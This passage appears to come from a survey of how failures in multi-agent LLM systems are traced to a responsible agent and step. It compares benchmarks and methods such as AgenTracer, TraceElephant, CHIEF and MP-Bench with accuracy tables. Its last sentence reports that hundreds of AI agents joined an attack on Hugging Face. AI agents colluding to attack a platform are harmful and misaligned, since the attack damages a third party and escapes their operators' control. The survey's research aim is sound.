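- For a successful run, a language model spoils a randomly chosen step. If the run then fails, that step gets the label.

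This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems. The labels are based on what the agents did after a change, not on an expert's guess about what they would have done. But agents may act differently when they repeat a task, a variation that Famas uses. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of succeeding on any new attempt, whatever the correction. After three useless corrections, there is a 66% chance that one of them has led to success and received the label. Labels from failed runs may therefore mark a step that is too early.

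The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict which agent failed and at which step. Half of the reward is for predicting the correct agent. The other half is scaled by exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the predicted step and the labelled one, so the model can also learn from near misses. The formula gives 1 for the exact step, 0.61 for a neighbouring step and 0.14 for a step two away.

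The table shows the results on Who&When without the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 read the whole log and had no special training.

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 60.3% | 5.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| AgenTracer (after training) | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |

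Training clearly helped the small model, especially at identifying the step where an agent failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also claim that AgenTracer consistently beats much larger models. In this comparison, it beat Sonnet 4 at identifying the agent, but not consistently at identifying the step. Sonnet 4 found the step slightly more often in the short logs, and AgenTracer found it in 12 of the long logs, compared with 11 for Sonnet 4.

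The test may also have been easier for AgenTracer than it looks, because the model may have trained on some of the same questions. Its training data included runs on GAIA tasks, and 128 of the 184 Who&When logs come from GAIA, although the logs themselves were new to the model.

*ASCon* later tested AgenTracer on the same kind of data AgenTracer's developers had used and reported lower step accuracy than they had, for example 43% instead of 58% on maths tasks. It may have used a different test split. *ASCon*'s own model found the right step in 63% of all cases, compared with 22% for AgenTracer. The 63% can't be compared with the results on Who&When, which are all much lower, because its labels come from the altered runs and not from people.

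### Aegis: a larger set without steps

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated 9,533 failures by tampering with successful runs. A language model changed an agent's instructions or output to introduce one of the 14 failure modes from MAST. In a maths task, for example, it might insert a plausible but wrong calculation. The researchers used settings meant to make the agents behave the same way each time, so that if a run then failed, the tampering was the cause.

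The labels identify the faulty agents and their failure modes but not the steps where the errors occurred, so a model trained on them doesn't learn to find the decisive error. Because a run can have several faulty agents, Kong and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of named agents that were at fault with the share of faulty agents that the model named. If one agent is at fault and the model names that agent and one other, its F1 is 67%. Who&When's own measure requires the model to name a single agent.

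| Qwen2.5-14B, F1 for naming agents | Aegis's own test | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% | 49.9% |
| After training on labelled examples | 76.5% | 51.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 54.4% |

Training on labelled examples more than doubled the score on generated failures but hardly changed it on natural ones. Longer training kept raising the score on generated failures but lowered it on natural ones. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model was learning the style of the generated data. They looked at the Who&When results when choosing how long to train, so even the small gain there doesn't come from a fully independent test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6% without this training.

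### Prompts that ask what a correction would change

The three original prompts ask for a mistake but don't make the model work out whether correcting it would have saved the run. *Abduct, Act, Predict*, or A2P, adds this in three steps, which the model carries out in a single answer. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, have it:

1. suggest a hidden reason for a suspicious action;
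2. state what the agent should have done instead;
3. imagine the next three to five turns and predict whether the task would now succeed.

For the museum run, the model might suggest that the web agent didn't check the date on the page. It would then replace the old prices with €10 and €5 and predict whether the calculator would still charge for two children. A2P therefore makes the model consider the right question, but nobody tests its prediction.

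With the model gpt-oss-120b, step accuracy rose from 16.7% to 47.5% on the short logs and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the long ones. The prompt increased processing time and text by only about 25%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from causal reasoning, because A2P also labels each step with its number and the agent's name. Weng and colleagues found that step accuracy collapsed without these labels. With the original whole-log prompt, the model had to work out a step's number from its place in the conversation, so some of its errors may have been counting errors.

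An AI system called DeepScientist did about 95% of the work for the paper, including the experiments and the writing, and the human researchers advise readers to treat the findings with caution.

### The best results of 2026

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy on the short logs. In its method, a language model first turns the log into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps and records their inputs and outputs. An arrow from one node to a later one means that the later node reused something from the earlier one in a way connected to the failure. A second model checks the graph against the log and corrects the graph.

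Another model then starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. In the museum run, it might start with the wrong total and follow the old prices back to the web agent. Each arrow has a note describing the error that the earlier node caused in the later one. The model moves the blame to the earlier node only if the original log confirms that the later node's output contains that error.

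The table compares this method with others on Who&When when none of them is given the correct answer. RAFFLES has one model propose a fault and others evaluate the proposal. CHIEF turns the log into a causal graph with a fixed hierarchy. The GPT-4o row repeats the 2025 results.

| Method | Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
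| Whole log | GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Whole log | Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| A2P | gpt-oss-120b | 65.4% | 47.5% | 58.6% | 29.3% |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 51.6% | not reported | 22.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. Opus 5 finds the right step in 46.4% of the short logs just by reading them, and adding the graph raises this by 8.8 points. Long logs remain hard, and the best step accuracy on them is 29.3% (17 of 58 logs), which three methods share. When Opus 5 reads a whole long log, it is no better at naming the responsible agent than GPT-4o was.

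The format of the log can matter as much as the model. Bakish and colleagues found that just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised step accuracy on the short logs from 20.6% to 48.4% with Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The gain with Opus 5 was only 2.4 points, perhaps because Opus 5 can already detect this structure in a raw log. With the full graph method, all four models they tested scored between 53% and 55%.

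This sensitivity makes it risky to compare figures from different papers. When Sonnet 4 reads whole short logs without the answer, it scores 20.6% in experiments by Bakish and colleagues but 38.8% in those by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. That 18-point gap is larger than most differences between competing methods. It can also be unclear which model produced a result. Bakish and colleagues list the A2P result under GPT-4o, while Weng and colleagues report using gpt-oss-120b.

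Comparisons within one paper are safer, but the margins can be small. With Sonnet 4, the graph method beats RAFFLES by 2.4 points on the short logs, a difference of three logs. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their predictions for short logs are within three steps of the label. This result is less impressive than it sounds because short logs have at most ten steps, so a seven-step window covers most or all of them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues left short logs out of their near-miss test for this reason.

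### Whether the attributions helped with repairs

Developers want to know which agent failed so they can fix the system. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that most multi-agent systems can't turn even a correct diagnosis into a change in how the team works.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of repair. They gave AgenTracer the log of a failed run, passed its explanation of the failure to the team of agents, and let them try again, for up to three rounds. Performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2% across three systems and several sets of tasks. Two older methods, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the team's work, did worse. By the third round, one had lowered a team's accuracy on GAIA by 5.5%.

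These results show that AgenTracer's feedback helped, but not that it helped because it named the right step. The feedback contains all of the model's reasoning about the failure, which may include hints about how to solve the task. A better test would also give the team equally detailed feedback about a wrong step. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by comparing guided and unguided revisions of their workflows.

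*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also reports a significant rise in task success from suggestions based on its attributions. It uses Shapley values, as in the roadworks case, to estimate each agent's influence. But its evidence comes from counterfactual simulation, so the result depends on how well the simulation predicts the repaired team's behavior.

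## Attributing failures with full records and re-execution

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it read beforehand. Suppose the web agent in the museum run reports the correct prices, €10 and €5, but the calculator uses €8 and €4. The calculator may have ignored the message, or the software that passes messages between agents may have dropped it, so that the calculator saw only last year's prices from an earlier step. The log of outputs would be the same in both cases, but a developer would have to fix the calculator in the first case and the message-passing software in the second.

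*Seeing the Whole Elephant* presents TraceElephant, a benchmark whose traces include each agent's inputs. A program between the agents and the language model copies every request and reply, so each step records the instructions, messages and other context the agent received. The traces also contain tool logs and metadata about the system, such as its prompts, tools and code. Each trace comes with a copy of the system that a developer can rerun.

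The researchers collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, accounts for 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One for 91. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the benchmark treats planning, coordination and tool use as separate components, and the task is to identify which of them was responsible.

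### What the missing inputs hide

The researchers also examined the 184 failures in Who&When and concluded that in at least 21% of them (about 39), a developer can't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. The experts who labeled these cases worked from the same logs, so some of their labels may be wrong, and a tool could be marked incorrect for naming the right step.

To measure how much the extra records help, the researchers removed parts of TraceElephant's traces. They used GPT-4o as an agent that could look up individual steps, and gave it the correct answer to each task.

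| What GPT-4o could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 54% | 17% |

The exact averages for full traces are 65.9% for agents and 30.3% for steps. Without the correct answer, they fall to 59.1% and 26.1%.

The paper reports that full traces improve step accuracy by 76%, from 17% to 30%, and agent accuracy by 22%. In percentage points, the gains are almost equal, at 13 for steps and 12 for agents, so the paper's conclusion that step accuracy is more sensitive to missing information holds only in relative terms.

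Even with full traces, GPT-4o named the wrong step in seven cases out of ten. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was only 8% when the labelled error was in the first third of the run, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. The researchers suggest that a bad plan at the start may cause no visible trouble until much later. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and describe all three models as relatively strong at this task.

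### Testing a suspected step by running it again

Because the systems still run, a developer can change a suspected step and see what happens. TraceElephant's method does this as follows:

1. A language model reads the trace and proposes up to three suspects. For each, it names a step, an agent and a mistake, and writes down the output it would expect without the mistake.
2. The system replays the run up to the suspected step.
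3. The method alters the input to that step to steer the agent away from the mistake.
4. The system continues for three more steps. The method checks whether the results match the expected output and whether the earlier trouble returns.

In the museum run, the method might tell the web agent to check the date on the price list. If the agent then reports €10 and €5 and the next steps use those prices, that supports the suspicion.

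Re-execution raised agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7% and step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Across the 220 failures, that means about two more agents and six more steps were identified correctly. The paper gives no margin of error, and gains this small could be partly due to chance.

The test also can't show that an error was decisive, meaning that correcting it would have made the run succeed, because it stops after three steps. The researchers stop early because a flaw in the system's design may cause the run to fail even after a good correction, and because every further step adds random variation. The language model also writes the expected output itself, so if it has misunderstood the task, the test may confirm its mistake.

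### Why one successful rerun proves little

A single rerun continued to the end would not settle the question either, because the agents may act differently each time. If 20% of continuations from the suspected step succeed without any correction, a useless correction will also appear to save the run 20% of the time.

Trying more corrections raises the risk of a false alarm, as it did for AgenTracer's labels. The method in *CausalFlow* (2026) has this risk because it gives a step the full score of 1 if any of several proposed replacements leads to success.

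A better test is to compare repeated runs with the correction to repeated runs without it. Suppose 6 of 10 corrected runs succeed, compared with 2 of 10 uncorrected runs. If the eight successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, six or more would be in the corrected group about 8% of the time. If 30 of 50 corrected runs succeed, compared with 10 of 50 uncorrected runs, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

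*Causal Agent Replay* regenerates each step many times and reports a confidence interval for the effect on the outcome. But regenerating a step also regenerates everything after it, which can make a harmless early step look important. For example, suppose only the second step matters in a failed run of three steps, and a new attempt at it succeeds half the time. Regenerating either the first or the second step then makes the run succeed half the time, because both give the second step another attempt. Regenerating the third step never helps. The tool therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose regeneration has a statistically clear effect, which here is the second. The evidence that this works comes from two small artificial systems with known causes, not from real failures.

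A rerun also has to start from the state the original run had reached. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld without changing it. Using the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them, they reproduced the printed outputs, database changes and test results of 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, they reproduced those of 68 runs.

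Most mismatches were harmless differences in the printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. If only the databases and test results have to match, the figures are 66 and 70. However, a live agent might react to changed text, which recorded code can't do.

Checking that copies of a saved state behave alike doesn't show that they reproduce the original run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) demonstrate in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that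 position removed every difference.

The final grade was the same in every case, and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors would lead to a wrong attribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes a failure by re-execution should measure how well the restored run matches the original. They found that none of the methods they examined, including TraceElephant's, reports this measurement.

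### One invented fact under different labelling rules

Three annotators labelled TraceElephant's failures using the full traces. They first worked independently, then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. So even experienced developers with complete records often chose different steps. It is unclear how many traces these figures cover, because the paper describes dividing the traces evenly among the annotators, and agreement can only be measured on traces that at least two people labelled.

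Agreement among annotators shows that they apply a rule in the same way, but another rule may give a different answer. Suppose a user asks a team how old a bridge was in 2000:

- Step 1: The researcher invents an opening year, 1932. The bridge actually opened in 1923.
- Step 2: The calculator correctly subtracts 1932 from 2000 and gets 68.
- Step 3: The verifier, whose job is to check facts against a source, approves the answer without checking.
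- Step 4: The writer sends "68 years" to the user. The right answer is 77.

Correcting either the researcher's step or the verifier's would have saved the run.

| Rule | Researcher | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Who&When) | responsible | not responsible |
| Missed chance of recovery (TraceElephant) | not responsible | responsible |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

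Under Who&When's rule, the researcher is responsible because its error came first. Under TraceElephant's rule, a mistake is recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it, so the verifier is responsible when it misses the mistake. If the team had no verifier, or one that checked only spelling, the researcher would be responsible under TraceElephant's rule too.

TraceElephant's formal definition is stricter than this rule because it requires every feasible continuation to fail. In the bridge run, the writer could still have noticed the wrong year at step 4, so failure was not inevitable when the verifier approved the answer. The verifier gets the label only because the annotators also consider which agent was supposed to check the answer.

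On the causal account, both agents have degree of responsibility 1, like the two cable layers who both stayed away in the roadworks case. The Shapley value divides the loss equally between them. *Causal Agent Replay* recovered a nearly equal split in one of its artificial systems, where the run fails only if two steps both go wrong. It estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

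For repair, TraceElephant's answer is often the most useful, because a working verifier would catch invented facts from any agent, while it is hard to stop a language model from ever inventing one. But the best repair depends on how much each agent can improve. Suppose the researcher invents a fact in 20% of runs and the verifier catches none of them. Improving the verifier to catch 90% would leave undetected inventions in 2% of runs, while halving the researcher's rate of invention would leave them in 10% of runs. If the verifier can't be given access to sources, improving the researcher makes more sense.

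For accountability, the causal account is better because it covers both agents. If one company supplied the researcher and another the verifier, a rule that names only one agent would clear the other agent's company, even though that agent could have prevented the failure. As in the roadworks case, whether a company was at fault also depends on what it had promised and what it knew.

A tool that names the researcher in the bridge run would be right under Who&When's labelling rules and wrong under TraceElephant's, so part of any gap between a tool's scores on the two benchmarks may come from the difference in rules.

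### Tracing an error through a causal graph

A causal graph can help distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. CHIEF, a tool presented in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), builds such a graph using only the original log. A language model divides the run into sub-tasks and extracts what each agent in a sub-task observed, thought and did, and what resulted. It then links sub-tasks, agents and individual steps according to how they depend on each other.

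For each sub-task, the model also writes criteria for success, since the log usually contains no correct intermediate results. CHIEF starts at the last sub-task and works backwards. Where a result misses its criteria, it looks for suspicious agents and then for suspicious steps, and applies these rules to them:

- If a step received correct input and produced a wrong result, the error began there.
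- If the input was already wrong, CHIEF follows the data back to the step where it first became wrong.
- If the agents are stuck in a loop, the planner is responsible if it keeps giving the same order despite errors. The agent carrying out the orders is responsible if the planner changes its approach and the results stay wrong.
- If a later step corrected the error, the earlier step gets no blame.

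In the bridge run, CHIEF should attribute the failure to the researcher, not the calculator, whose input was already wrong. This matches the rule in Who&When, the only benchmark on which Wang, Wu and colleagues tested CHIEF.

The table compares CHIEF with Famas, which repeats the whole task many times. Both had the correct answer.

| | CHIEF | Famas |
|---|---|---|
| Short logs: right agent | 76.8% | 55.6% |
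| Short logs: right step | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| Long logs: right agent | 77.6% | 62.1% |
| Long logs: right step | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Tokens per short log | 19,504 | 116,660 |
| Tokens per long log | 55,085 | 431,620 |

CHIEF is cheaper and usually more accurate, but Famas is still better at finding the right action in long logs. Part of CHIEF's advantage comes from the language model it uses. It found the right step in 52% of the short logs with DeepSeek-V3.2, but in only 33% with Qwen3-235B.

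On the long logs, giving the model only the graph lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38% but raised step accuracy from 5% to 19%. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the dense information overloads the model unless the model also has a procedure for searching the graph. Adding the success criteria and the rules for assigning responsibility raised agent accuracy to 78% and step accuracy to 29%.

CHIEF infers what a correction would have changed without rerunning the system to check. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the language model draws a false link or writes a wrong criterion, the mistake may carry over into the diagnosis. They also note that CHIEF looks for one decisive error, so it may not work when many small mistakes add up to a failure.

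### Failures with more than one culprit

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure must have a single culprit. Suppose a team could answer a question by searching the web or writing code, and starts with code. One expert may call this the first mistake, while another considers it a reasonable plan and blames a later step.

The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 logs from Magentic-One and from automatically assembled teams. Three experts independently examined every step of every log. They could mark any number of steps, and for each marked step they gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours in total.

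| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them instead of choosing one label. In the bridge run, the researcher's invention and the verifier's approval could tie for first. A developer would start with the steps that all three experts marked.

The low agreement doesn't prove that most failures have several equally good explanations. In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what counts as a correct approach, and marking every harmful step leaves more room for disagreement than naming the single most important one. When only one expert marked a step, that expert may have viewed the task differently or made an error, or the other two may have missed the step.

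In and colleagues also had language models read each log three times, ranked the steps by how often the models named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. Their score gives the most weight to the top places and is 1 if the two rankings match.

| Method | Magentic-One logs | Automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1, three readings | 0.37 | 0.78 |
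| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three readings | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, one reading each | 0.49 | 0.82 |

Combining different models worked better than asking one model three times. In and colleagues found that different models disagreed with each other more than repeated readings by one model did, and suggest that each model notices different problems.

They conclude that language models seemed bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. The scores partly support this, since every model did better than chance. But the new measure gives credit for partly correct rankings, so we can't compare its scores directly with the share of exactly right steps on Who&When. The Magentic-One scores also leave much room for improvement.

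A ranking can include several agents, which is useful because some failures involve far more than two. METR, an AI safety organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
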